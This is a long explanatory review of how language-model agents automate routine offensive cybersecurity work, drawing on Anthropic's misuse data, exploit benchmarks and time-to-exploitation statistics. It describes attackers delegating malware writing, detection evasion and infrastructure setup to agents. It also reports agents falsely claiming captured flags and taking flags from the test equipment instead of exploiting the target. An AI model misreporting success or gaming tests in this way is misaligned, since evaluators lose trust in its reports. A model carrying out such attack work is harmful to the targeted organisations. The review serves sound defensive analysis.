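# How far language-model agents automate routine offensive cybersecurity tasks

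## What counts as a routine offensive task, and what does an agent add?

An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer system, usually to steal data, spy, extort money or cause damage. Some intrusions depend on an original discovery, such as a software flaw that nobody else knows about, but much of the work is repetitive. Attackers look for machines with outdated software, try attacks that have worked elsewhere, write short programs to collect and move files, and rent servers to work from. A routine offensive task is a step like these, which follows known patterns and needs no new discovery.

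Since 2023, researchers have been giving such tasks to language-model agents, and attackers have begun to do the same. A language-model agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that repeatedly runs software tools, reads the results and chooses its next action.

Much of the public knowledge about routine attack work comes from penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Happe (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, argues that this work is largely pattern-matching. Professional testers say in interviews that they find the same flaws and unsafe settings from job to job, and that they reuse attacks that worked before. The targets are also similar, since more than 90% of the Global Fortune 1000 companies manage their user accounts with the same Microsoft product, Active Directory. There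 are few studies of how testers work, so the argument relies partly on professional experience.

### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists usually describe an intrusion as a series of stages. The Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages in a fixed order, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Hackers or Hallucinators?*). MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attacker behaviour, which is more detailed.

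*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces the catalogue to exercises on MITRE's own network, in which one team imitated real attackers and another tried to detect them. Both teams needed the same list of behaviours. MITRE drew up the first version in 2013 and published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. A tactic is a short-term goal, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of reaching it. By October 2026, the part of the catalogue covering company networks had grown to 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to that month's release notes (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Studies that use older versions count 14 tactics because MITRE did not split one of them in two until April 2026.

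The 15 tactics fall roughly into four stages.

| Stage | ATT&CK tactics | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and preparation | Reconnaissance, Resource Development | Information about the target, and the servers, accounts and tools for attacking it |
| First access | Initial Access, Execution | A way into the network and the ability to run code there |
| Work inside the network | Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Stealth, Defense Impairment, Command and Control | Lasting access, higher permissions, passwords, a picture of the network and control of more machines, without detection |
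| Theft or damage | Collection, Exfiltration, Impact | The data itself, or the power to alter, interrupt or destroy systems |

Attackers vary the order shown in this table to suit the target and their own resources, which is why ATT&CK prescribes no fixed order, as O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. The Adversary's Modus Operandi* explains. For example, an attacker who has just reached a new machine often goes back to looking around.

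Four kinds of routine task recur across these stages. The first is scanning, which begins most attacks. MITRE's *Active Scanning* describes scans that check whether a target's software and version fit an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of a flaw. Scans also find misconfigurations, which are unsafe settings such as a default password or an exposed service. Attackers scan again once they are inside the network, where they know little about the other machines.

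Testing known exploits belongs mainly to first access. A known vulnerability is a publicly disclosed flaw, usually with a patch available, and the attacker hopes the target's owner has not installed the patch. If the exploit works, the attacker gains a foothold, which is initial access to one machine. Known exploits are also useful later, for gaining higher permissions and for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network.

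Setting up infrastructure is part of preparing an attack. MITRE lists renting servers, registering domain names and creating email and cloud accounts, some of which attackers get through free trials. Writing scripts is part of several stages rather than a stage of its own, since attackers need small programs to sort scan results, repeat login attempts, search files and pack up stolen data.

An ATT&CK label does not show whether a task was routine. MITRE's entry for developing exploits covers both people who find flaws themselves and people who work from published information. At the other extreme, Strom and colleagues note that one technique includes running a basic network command that administrators use every day.

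### Automation before language models

Attackers had automated much of this work long before they had language models. Scanners could check large numbers of machines for outdated software. Collections of ready-made exploits saved attackers from writing their own, and MITRE records that attackers download, buy or steal them. Botnets, which are networks of compromised machines that carry out coordinated instructions, let attackers work at scale. Attackers could also rent a botnet by subscription instead of building one, or buy access to a compromised network from a broker instead of breaking in themselves.

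*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how programs found and exploited flaws without human help in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Researchers could therefore fully automate an attack a decade ago in a setting built for it.

Ordinary networks were harder because they produce results that nobody planned for. Xu and colleagues describe earlier software agents as dependent on predefined rules and unable to adapt flexibly. In Happe's example, a failed attack may lock an account or crash a server, changing the network after the tool has examined it. A rule-based tool keeps using its outdated information unless its programmers wrote code to correct it. Each tool also handled only its own kind of target, so when a tester working through a company's internal machines came across a web server, or a password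 left in a text file, the tester had to notice it and decide what to do with it.

People therefore did the joining, and experts expected this to continue. In a 2021 survey that Happe reviews, Mirsky and colleagues judged AI too immature for attacks that proceed "without human supervision and aid". They thought botnets were unlikely to be able to handle systems as varied as those in an organisation's network on their own any time soon.

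### What the loop adds to a script

A language model by itself takes one prompt and returns one response. An agent repeats a cycle, often many times. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle in four steps. The agent observes the current state, such as the output of a scan, selects an action, executes it, and reasons over the result to decide on the next step.

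The scaffold is the software around the model that makes this possible. It gives the model tools and often a way to divide up a large job. It also supplies memory, so that after fifty steps the agent still has a record of which machines it has scanned and which ideas have failed.

A fixed script can branch too, but only where its author foresaw a choice. An agent chooses each step after seeing the last result, so it can respond to an unfamiliar error message by trying something else, where a script would stop or carry on despite the error. Peng and colleagues found something similar when testing 13 open-source agentic offensive frameworks, which are ready-made scaffolds, usually built for authorised testing, that let a model run attack tools. When they removed some of the tools from one framework, the agent wrote its own code to replace them and scored about the same, though this helped little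 on the hardest tasks.

The same freedom makes agents less dependable than scripts. Happe notes that the same agent finds different routes of attack each time it is run against the same test network. Agents also misreport success. Peng and colleagues tested 13 frameworks on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice targets where finding a hidden string proves that the attack worked. Eight of the 13 reported an invented string at least once. Happe considers small amounts of invention tolerable in this field, because a false idea about a way in is like a tester's hypothesis, and trying it on the target soon disproves it. This argument does not apply to false reports of success, because an agent may stop after making one, before anything disproves it.

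At least until recently, ATT&CK was poorly suited to recording what the loop adds. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched misuse of the AI company Anthropic's models to the catalogue as it was before the April 2026 release. Every action they observed had an entry, but there was no entry for a model chaining actions without a person in between or deciding to change course during an attack. They thought these were the features that set the most dangerous attackers apart. MITRE's October 2026 release added several AI-enabled techniques and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

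### Four degrees of delegation

How much an agent contributes depends on how much a person hands over. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, whose survey of penetration testers uses the distinction, separate four degrees according to how person and model divide the decisions and the execution:

- **Local assistance.** The person conducts the attack and asks for help with one thing, such as the meaning of an error message.
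- **Subtask delegation.** The model carries out a bounded piece of work, for instance a scan of one group of machines, and the person decides what to do with the result.
- **Joint decision making.** Person and model work out the direction of the attack together.
- **Goal-level delegation.** The person sets the goal, the scope and the constraints. The model then picks the directions, plans the steps and executes them one after another under human supervision.

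An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 comes close to the last of these. Guru and colleagues report that the operators gave strategic direction while the model explored the victims' networks and adapted to what it found. Even with the goal delegated, the attackers still made one consequential decision themselves by directing the final removal of the data.

Interactive use gradually becomes autonomous as people delegate larger pieces of work, and Happe observes that the two are the same once the delegated task is to break into a whole system. Heavy use can also involve little autonomy, since a tester might consult a model at every stage and still make every decision. As Yu and colleagues point out, existing evaluations mostly measure what a system achieves alone, and a poor result there does not rule out that the same model could greatly help someone who steers it.

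### Time, money and skill

An attack requires time, money and skill, and automation can change each of them separately. Time here means elapsed time, from the start of a task to its result, which differs from working time. An agent that runs overnight may take eight hours but need only ten minutes of a person's attention. Elapsed time matters most with known vulnerabilities, because the owner may install the patch at any moment. Money covers servers, tools, wages and the fees for running a model. Skill is what the attacker has to know to carry out the task or to notice that it has gone wrong.

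Peng and colleagues put the price of a comprehensive penetration test at 2,500 to 50,000 US dollars, and report that about 71% of projects have to fit into a single week. These figures give some idea of the scale of the work without agents. The prices are for authorised testing, which includes a written report and care for the client's systems, so they show what skilled labour costs but are a poor guide to the cost of a crime.

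Happe compares scripts, which are tedious to write but cost very little to run, with agents, which are fairly cheap to build but expensive to run. By that reasoning, a script still suits a task that comes up ten thousand times in the same form, while an agent is worth its fees when the task varies a little each time. Criminal markets have long offered a similar exchange, letting attackers use money in place of skill by renting a botnet or buying access to a network. An unskilled attacker with an agent should therefore be compared with an unskilled attacker who has a budget, as well as with one who has nothing.

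### Known flaws and new ones

Finding a new flaw is a different kind of work from testing for a known one, which is much narrower and often quick. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's maker does not know about, so no patch exists. Someone looking for one has no database entry to consult or published exploit to adapt, and cannot tell beforehand whether there is anything to find. Happe accordingly separates practitioners, who apply known attacks in their daily work, from the security researchers who supply them with new ones.

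A task that needs expertise can become routine, partly because vulnerabilities are published. After a flaw that took an expert to discover is disclosed, others can look it up, and MITRE notes that attackers may follow public vulnerability databases.

Better models also change what counts as routine. In November 2024 Google disclosed that its research agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a database program. The following year the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. Heelan chose the code and the type of flaw to look for, then ran the model 100 times, and 8 of the runs identified the flaw correctly. Happe takes this as a sign of real capability with little reliability, which seems right for a single run. But repeating a run takes hardly any human effort, so this kind of search has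 started to resemble routine work, even if someone still has to sort the 8 correct answers from the other 92. By June 2026 Guru and colleagues were describing a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws.

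## Which tasks do attackers hand to language models?

An AI company can see what people ask its models to do, so its records of misuse are the most direct public evidence of which tasks attackers delegate. The most detailed of these records comes from Anthropic. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) called the study the clearest public account so far of what attackers ask an AI model to do in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*.

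### How Anthropic chose and classified the accounts

The study could include only accounts that Anthropic had noticed through automated detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners or public information. Guru and colleagues then kept only those whose malicious activity they could describe in enough detail to classify. The 832 accounts are therefore a subset of those that Anthropic investigated and banned in that period.

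For each account, the team summarised the activity, picked out the attacker behaviours in the summary and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics then in the catalogue and 482 of its techniques and sub-techniques.

That comes to about 17 observations per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques, so the study seems to count each technique about once per account, however often the person used it. If so, the figures measure how many accounts used a model for a task, but not how much work the model did.

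Guru and colleagues report some results as shares of accounts and others as shares of observations, which can differ widely. Lateral movement appears in 54 accounts, 6.5% of the total, but makes up only 0.7% of the observations. The share of accounts is the better guide to how common a use is, because shares of observations also depend on how finely MITRE divides each tactic. One account can produce many observations under a tactic that has many techniques.

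### Mostly preparation

The figures below are all shares of accounts. They overlap, since most people used a model for several things.

| Use of the model | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack tools of any kind | 69% |
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Hiding code from security software | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Disabling or tampering with security software | 55% |
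| Inserting malicious code into legitimate running programs | 30% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Attackers mainly wanted help building tools, making them harder to detect and gathering data. The later stages of an attack (gaining higher permissions, moving laterally, exfiltrating data and causing damage) together made up only 8.7% of observations.

The ATT&CK labels can make the attackers look more active inside networks than they were. ATT&CK treats hiding code and disabling security software as steps an attacker takes during an intrusion, and 84.4% of the accounts showed some behaviour of this kind. But people can write code for these purposes long before they break in anywhere. Verizon, the American telecommunications company, used an earlier version of the data, covering 793 accounts, and explains that it includes both people who had the model write code for a technique and people who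 had it carry the technique out. Even the 6.5% figure may therefore overstate how many accounts had a model move through a live network, since some may only have asked for code to use later. Cardiet and colleagues, who work for a company that sells attack detection, likewise conclude that most of this AI use happens on the attackers' own machines, where defenders cannot see it.

About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run programs as well as write them. But their users seem mostly to have given it limited tasks and carried out the attacks themselves.

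Some common parts of real attacks, such as targeting cloud services and Microsoft's Active Directory, were also uncommon in the data. One possible reason is that attackers were content with existing tools for this work. Another is that many of them never reached a large company's network.

### Writing scripts

Script writing is the routine task with the strongest evidence. Of the 574 accounts that developed tools, 560 wrote malware, which is software made to harm or secretly control a computer. Anthropic used a broad category that covers custom scripts and programs for managing large numbers of online accounts, as well as code that hides inside other software. The 67% who wrote malware therefore include people who may have written only a short script, and there is no separate figure for scripts.

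Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) assessed how routine the requests were by counting, for each technique, the known malicious programs and attack tools that MITRE lists as using it. The median was 55 known examples, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one example or none. Most attackers were asking for things existing tools could already do, such as hiding files or removing traces of an intrusion.

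This measure can miss some new behaviour because every behaviour in the data has an existing ATT&CK label. Verizon acknowledges that "rare" here means uncommon within the catalogue, so a new way of carrying out an old technique would count as common.

An attacker may still have good reason to rewrite an old tool, because security software recognises many known tools by characteristic pieces of their code and may miss a new version. 65% of accounts used models to hide code, which suggests that avoiding detection was a frequent aim. Sophos (2026), a security company, reports that one group used AI agents to try successive ways past security software faster than a human developer could have. Sophos has seen only limited evidence of entirely new types of attack.

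AI agents can also write larger programs quickly. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) reports that Verizon's review of the year includes the December 2025 discovery of VoidLink, a malware framework that an AI agent wrote in six days. This is a single, striking case, so it is a poor guide to what most attackers get from a model.

Much less is known about the quality of the code. Neither Guru and colleagues nor Verizon's analysts report an error rate, how often a script worked the first time, or how much a person had to repair. A count of people who asked for malware doesn't measure quality, because it includes those whose programs never ran.

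Phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files, accounted for 44% of the AI-assisted methods of first access in the Anthropic data. In Verizon's records of real incidents, however, the proportion that began with phishing has barely changed over the past few years. Writing a message is a different task from writing a script, but the comparison shows that attackers can use models heavily for a task without succeeding at it more often.

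A high error rate would also matter less once an agent runs its own code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who gave an agent a general goal and let it write scripts, run them and try again until it had finished. They often did not understand the systems they were attacking. An espionage group had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it whenever a product recognised it. In such cases the agent can find and correct a fault that the attacker never notices, so the useful measure would be the number and cost of the attempts it needs. Anthropic gives no such figures for these cases.

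### Setting up infrastructure

There are only a few known cases of attackers using models for infrastructure, and no figure shows how many attackers do this. ATT&CK has had a category for it since 2020, but Guru and colleagues publish no percentage for it. They say only that, in the second half of their study, more specialised attackers were using models to build command-and-control systems, which attackers use to direct compromised machines.

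The clearest case is the espionage group that rebuilt its malware, a group that Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state activity. It used AI to research and register domain names and to configure the servers that sent its phishing emails, which is most of the work of setting up infrastructure. It also automated sending the messages and watching for victims. The person in charge stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

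A second group, which spoke Chinese, used Claude for several lines of work at once. One was building and maintaining systems for collecting intelligence, and some of the collection continued while the operators were away. Here an agent appears to have helped create the infrastructure and then kept it running.

Anthropic selected these cases because they were among the most notable it had found. They show that some attackers can hand over nearly the whole task, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

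There is little information on quality here either. One criminal in the same collection of cases ran ten rented cloud servers that searched phone apps for passwords and access keys. The criminal left one server's address and several access tokens exposed, which could have helped investigators. Anthropic does not attribute these mistakes to the model, and people made such mistakes long before they had agents.

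Google's published examples mostly concern tasks other than setting up servers. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* describes a group with suspected links to China that used Gemini, Google's model, to research unfamiliar types of system. A North Korean group used Gemini to research cryptocurrency and to look for data belonging to wallet applications. Google Cloud also describes a mature underground market in AI tools that help with phishing, malware development and the search for vulnerabilities.

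This task rarely appears in the records, perhaps partly because a request to register a domain or configure a mail server looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or a small business, so an AI company has little reason to flag it. Attackers may also have less need for an agent, since hosting companies let customers create servers with ordinary scripts. Part of the work is just buying services. MITRE ATT&CK's *Acquire Infrastructure* (2020) lists several groups that used commercial VPN services, which hide where internet traffic comes from.

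Attackers now acquire access to AI models before an operation. Anthropic found several groups stealing the digital keys that connect its customers' software to its models. An attacker with such a key can run an agent at the customer's expense, and the activity appears under the customer's name. One politically motivated attacker ran a campaign for a month using only stolen keys.

### A small shift in tasks and a large rise in risk ratings

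Between the first and second halves of the year studied, attackers' use of models shifted somewhat towards work inside networks. Account discovery, finding out what user accounts exist on a compromised system, rose by 8.9%, and automated transfer of stolen data out of networks rose by 6.2%. Tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

Guru and colleagues call this shift subtle. If the percentages are relative changes, as the wording suggests, a technique that appeared 100 times in the first half of the study would have appeared about 109 times in the second. The most common techniques and the median number of techniques per account stayed largely the same. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's shorter summary of the study, puts it more strongly, saying that attackers are increasingly applying AI deeper in an attack. The changes are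 in that direction, but they are small.

The risk ratings changed far more. In the first six months, Anthropic rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher, and in the second six months it rated 56% that way. The ratings come from a score between 0 and 100, which is the sum of three parts:

- **Threat, up to 35 points.** This covers the person's intent and technical skill, efforts to avoid detection, and any intelligence about them.
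- **Vulnerability, up to 35 points.** This reflects how far the model could help with the harm requested. Tools that can automate actions, such as Claude Code, receive the most points.
- **Impact, up to 30 points.** This covers actual or possible consequences, as judged by investigators and by classifiers, which are automated systems that look for harmful use.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors, so a zero in any one makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues explain that they added theirs so that a partial danger would remain visible. Someone who clearly means harm and has built working malware still receives a substantial score, even with no known victim. The drawback is that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so a rise from 33% to 56% means that more accounts looked worrying to Anthropic, not that more attacks worked.

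Nearly all of the rise seems to have been from low risk to medium. Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts in the earlier version of the data were rated high or critical. Over the whole year, roughly half of the accounts scored medium or higher. Because the cutoff between low and medium is near the middle of the range, a small general increase in scores can move many accounts above it.

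Guru and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to people who used models for the most harmful activities, including lateral movement, stealing stored passwords and placing hidden control programs on web servers. They also saw more people with low or moderate skill using models during live operations. Lateral movement alone cannot explain the increase. Only 54 accounts used a model for it all year, while the increase was about 94 accounts if both halves of the year had similar numbers of accounts.

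The 54 accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique distinguished risky accounts as well. Part of this link may come from how the score is calculated, since Guru and colleagues say lateral movement is among the most heavily weighted activities.

Improved detection could also explain the rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic may have become better at catching dangerous users, which would change the mix of accounts in the sample. The classifiers also contribute directly to the impact part of the score, and Verizon lists the number of times an account triggered detection among the signals behind the ratings. A more sensitive classifier could therefore raise the scores even if attackers' behavior did not change.

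Another difficulty is that Claude did part of the grading, judging each person's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. To see how much this mattered, Guru and colleagues ranked the accounts again without the skill grade. The top six stayed in the same order, and the two rankings of all 832 accounts had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical order.

This is reassuring about the ranking, although two scores that share most of their parts will usually agree. It does not resolve the question about the rise over time. To test that, people could regrade a sample of accounts from each half of the year without knowing which half each account came from.

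### Attackers outside the sample

Anthropic can study only the attackers it catches using its models. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer leaves no record with any AI company. A careful attacker can also divide the work into requests that look harmless, or spread it over several companies' models. The most capable attackers are probably the best at avoiding detection, which would make the study underestimate advanced uses.

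The requirement for detailed evidence may bias the sample the other way. A person who asks a model for help with 16 different techniques leaves much more evidence than one who asks a single question about an error message. The sample therefore probably leaves out light users, and the typical attacker may rely on models less than the typical account in the study.

An account is also not the same as an attacker, although Guru and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. One group may have several accounts, and people who use stolen keys appear under someone else's account.

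Other organisations report the same general trend but give little data to compare with the shares by task. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts see both criminals and state-backed groups increasingly using AI to automate and scale up their attacks. Two months later, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a count by the security company CrowdStrike in which attacks by adversaries who use AI rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025. That count covers all of those adversaries' attacks, so it cannot show which tasks they gave to a model.

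Anthropic's later cases, which date from December 2025 to August 2026, look quite different from its 832 accounts. In most of the later cases that were cyber operations, AI systems directly carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Some of this difference may reflect real change, since most of the cases are more recent. But Anthropic picked them for being notable and new, whereas it picked the 832 accounts for being well documented. Until someone repeats the larger count with the same method, it will be unclear whether ordinary attackers have also moved from asking for code to having AI carry out the attack.

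## How well do agents exploit known vulnerabilities?

Anthropic's records show what attackers ask models to write, but not how often the results work. Researchers have tested how well agents exploit known vulnerabilities by giving them copies of flawed software to attack. Agents can do well on these tests when they have a description of the flaw, and recent models often succeed without one on practice websites. There is weaker evidence that this ability has made real attacks faster.

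### From disclosure to attack

A vulnerability usually becomes known when someone finds a flaw and reports it to the software's maker, who writes a patch. Many flaws then receive an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, a public catalogue that gives each one a number and a short description. Many disclosures contain no step-by-step instructions, as Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, so an attacker still has to work out how to use the flaw. If the attacker or a researcher then publishes a working exploit, others can copy it.

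Microsoft (2026) points out in a summary of its annual Digital Defense Report that patches also help attackers, because every fix draws attention to the flaw it closes. It warns that AI is making it faster and more reliable to identify a flaw from its patch.

Systems remain exposed until their owners install the patch, and many owners delay. Tenable (2026), a security company that supplied data for Verizon's 2026 report, says the time between disclosure and repair is growing. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, now recommends patching some of the most dangerous flaws within three days, according to *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit.

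Once a working exploit is public, an ordinary script can try it on many machines. An agent could therefore make the most difference earlier, by turning a vulnerability's description or patch into a working exploit before owners have protected their systems.

### The 2024 Illinois study

In 2024, Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested whether an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 15 published vulnerabilities. Fourteen came from the CVE database, and the other came from an academic paper and resembled an attack that had cost a cryptocurrency exchange $50 million. The agent received a description of each vulnerability and had five attempts to exploit it, using copies of the vulnerable software isolated from real users.

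The GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities, or 87%. GPT-3.5 and eight freely downloadable models exploited none. One of GPT-4's two failures involved a website that the agent could not navigate. The other involved a vulnerability whose detailed description was in Chinese, which may have confused the agent because its instructions were in English.

The 87% figure counts a flaw as exploited if any of the five attempts worked. Single attempts succeeded only 40% of the time. An attempt cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per success. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for an expert, but they assumed the expert would need half an hour per flaw and did not time anyone.

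Without the descriptions, the agent exploited one flaw out of 15, or 7%. It identified the right flaw in five cases, so finding the flaw was only part of the difficulty. The agent took an average of 21 actions, compared with 24 when it had the descriptions, even though it had much more to look for. Fang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because GPT-4 could process only a limited amount of text at once.

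Fifteen flaws are too few to give a precise success rate. In a random sample of that size, 13 successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 96%. This sample was also not random, because Fang and colleagues could use only open-source software that they managed to get running in a test environment. That excluded the closed-source products many companies depend on. Most of the flaws were in web applications, and five were forms of cross-site scripting, a common flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser.

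The agent could also search the web, so some of its successes may have relied on instructions that someone else had published. The success rates do not separate these from attacks the agent worked out itself. Two older, widely used security tools scored zero, but the comparison is weak because several of the flaws were of kinds that the tools could not be expected to handle.

The agent exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended, which makes it less likely that its success came from memory. It also exploited all four older flaws, but with so few cases the difference in success rates means little.

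### Larger and stricter tests

Later benchmarks were designed to fix some of these problems. CVE-Bench uses only web application flaws that score at least 9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Each task has two versions, one that describes the flaw and one in which the agent has to find it by interacting with the application.

Even so, CVE-Bench scores are hard to compare over time, because a rise can reflect a change in the test as well as a better model. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a new agent, reports that an audit found problems with the original scoring, which the second version fixed. A further update stopped counting the ability to place a file on the server as a success and required the agent to run code there instead. Published results come from different versions of the benchmark and from agents with different scaffolds and amounts of information,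 so *CyberEvolver* presents them as a record of progress, not a controlled ranking.

LiveCVEBench, which *CVE-Factory* (2026) introduced, addresses a different weakness of benchmarks. A fixed set of flaws gets older, and newer models may have read about them in training. LiveCVEBench started with 190 tasks in 14 programming languages, and new flaws are added as they appear. *CVE-Factory* compared each model's results on flaws published before and after the model's release. Every model did worse on the newer flaws except Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one scaffold.

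This suggests that familiarity accounts for some of the models' success. But *CVE-Factory* also reports that the kinds of flaws being disclosed have changed, so the newer ones may be harder. The tasks also differ from an attack because the agent receives something like a user's bug report and has to work out what is wrong, so the results measure diagnosis more than exploitation.

Descriptions also make a large difference on CyberGym, a benchmark that normally gives the model both a program's code and a description of the bug. Koyalwar notes in *Watching Agents Work* that solve rates fall to 3.5% when the model has only the code. That figure comes from a 2025 paper, and models have improved greatly since then. Like the drop from 87% to 7% in the Illinois study, it shows how much a score can depend on what the agent is told beforehand. An attacker exploiting a known vulnerability normally has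 a description, so the scores achieved with one are the relevant ones for this task. Working without a description is closer to searching for new flaws.

### Recognition or methodical testing?

In 2026, Koyalwar, a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, studied how agents reach their results by giving several models 54 practice websites to attack and reading the records of the runs. The models had no source code or hints. The websites were built for testing and do not represent a set of published CVE entries, but the audit shows what agents do when nobody tells them which flaw to look for.

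Human testers learn to map the target first, then list everything that might be open to attack, and then try to exploit it. Koyalwar found that the agents seldom did this. In most successful runs, the model guessed the exact type of flaw from the look of one part of the website, with reasoning such as "this is classic SSRF" (server-side request forgery, a well-known type of web flaw). These guesses were nearly always right, and they were faster and cheaper than a systematic search.

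The failures support the same conclusion, that lack of a method is not the main reason agents fail. Koyalwar read 54 failures by hand and found only one in which the agent failed to find the flaw, which is the failure a missing method would mostly cause. In 46 of them, the agent attacked the right flaw but could not finish. One agent worked out the whole attack correctly but failed because it formatted one character wrongly. Another found the right address in a file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong address.

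On these targets, agents succeeded mainly by recognizing the vulnerability and failed mainly because they executed the exploit poorly. GPT-4 had shown a similar weakness in 2024, when it identified five flaws without being given their descriptions but exploited only one. The 2026 agents seem much better at identifying flaws, but the two studies used different targets, so comparing them does not measure the improvement.

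However, practice websites favour guessing because each one contains a flaw by design, usually of a type covered in textbooks and online tutorials. On a company's network, most services may have no flaw that the agent can exploit, and the agent has no way of knowing which ones do. Guessing would fail more often there, and a methodical search might be worth the extra work.

The strongest freely downloadable model, Kimi K3, solved 45 of the 54 websites in a run that cost about $24. The four downloadable models together solved 52, compared with 48 for the Anthropic models in the study, a gap that Koyalwar considers too small to mean anything. The study did not include Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, because their safeguards blocked the work. An attacker can therefore get strong results on such targets from a model that runs on private hardware.

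But agents did not always solve a website by exploiting the intended flaw. Half of the successful runs departed from the intended route, and 27% of those used a different exploit. Six of the websites revealed the hidden string without any exploitation, one of them after an ordinary purchase. In a smaller set of runs that Koyalwar checked for side channels, about a quarter obtained the string through one. Some agents took it from the equipment running the test.

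Unlike a researcher, an attacker has no reason to care whether a way in was the intended one, so an unexpected exploit is still a real success. Taking a string from the test equipment doesn't count, because a real target has no such equipment. Solve rates can also be too low, since an agent that fails once may succeed with more attempts or better instructions. Koyalwar tried two ways of separating inability from bad luck or poor instructions, and the methods' results differed about fivefold.

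### How soon do attacks follow disclosure?

If agents can cheaply turn vulnerability descriptions into exploits, attacks might follow disclosure sooner. Several organisations have tried to measure this delay, but they use different start and end points.

| Source | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From discovery "in the wild" to weaponisation, meaning a usable exploit | Median under 24 hours |
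| Microsoft | From disclosure to exploitation | Fewer than 10 days |
| VulnCheck | From publication of a CVE entry to a place on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws | Median of 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025 |

Microsoft's first figure measures how quickly someone produces an exploit, and the second measures how quickly attackers use one. Both cover July 2025 to June 2026. Microsoft also reports that CISA added more than 110 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities between November 2025 and May 2026, most of them within a week of disclosure. Such lists include only flaws that attackers have used, so they show how quickly attackers exploit those flaws but don't represent the typical flaw, which attackers never exploit.

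VulnCheck's interval is much longer, partly because its list includes many old flaws that attackers only recently started exploiting, or were only recently caught exploiting. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to the list in 2025 and reports that fewer than half had CVE numbers from that year.

The median fell from 120 days to 80, but VulnCheck's other figures do not show faster exploitation in the first days after disclosure. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) found that attackers had exploited 23.6% of the flaws on its 2024 list on or before the day the CVE entry appeared, and 28.96% of those on its 2025 list. In the first half of 2026 the share fell back to 23.43%. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the number of flaws exploited within 31 days stayed steady at roughly 200. The shorter median must therefore come mostly from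 flaws that had been public for more than a month.

### How much of the change is due to AI?

Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) counts nearly 40,000 new CVE entries for disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026, on course for about twice the previous total. AI has contributed to this rise by helping researchers find flaws.

More disclosures can shorten the time to exploitation even if attackers don't change their methods or work faster. When the number of new flaws doubles, they make up a larger share of the flaws attackers can choose from, so the typical exploited flaw is younger. This could explain part of the fall in VulnCheck's median.

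Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) gives the main figures. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 had been exploited. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) also finds that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws.

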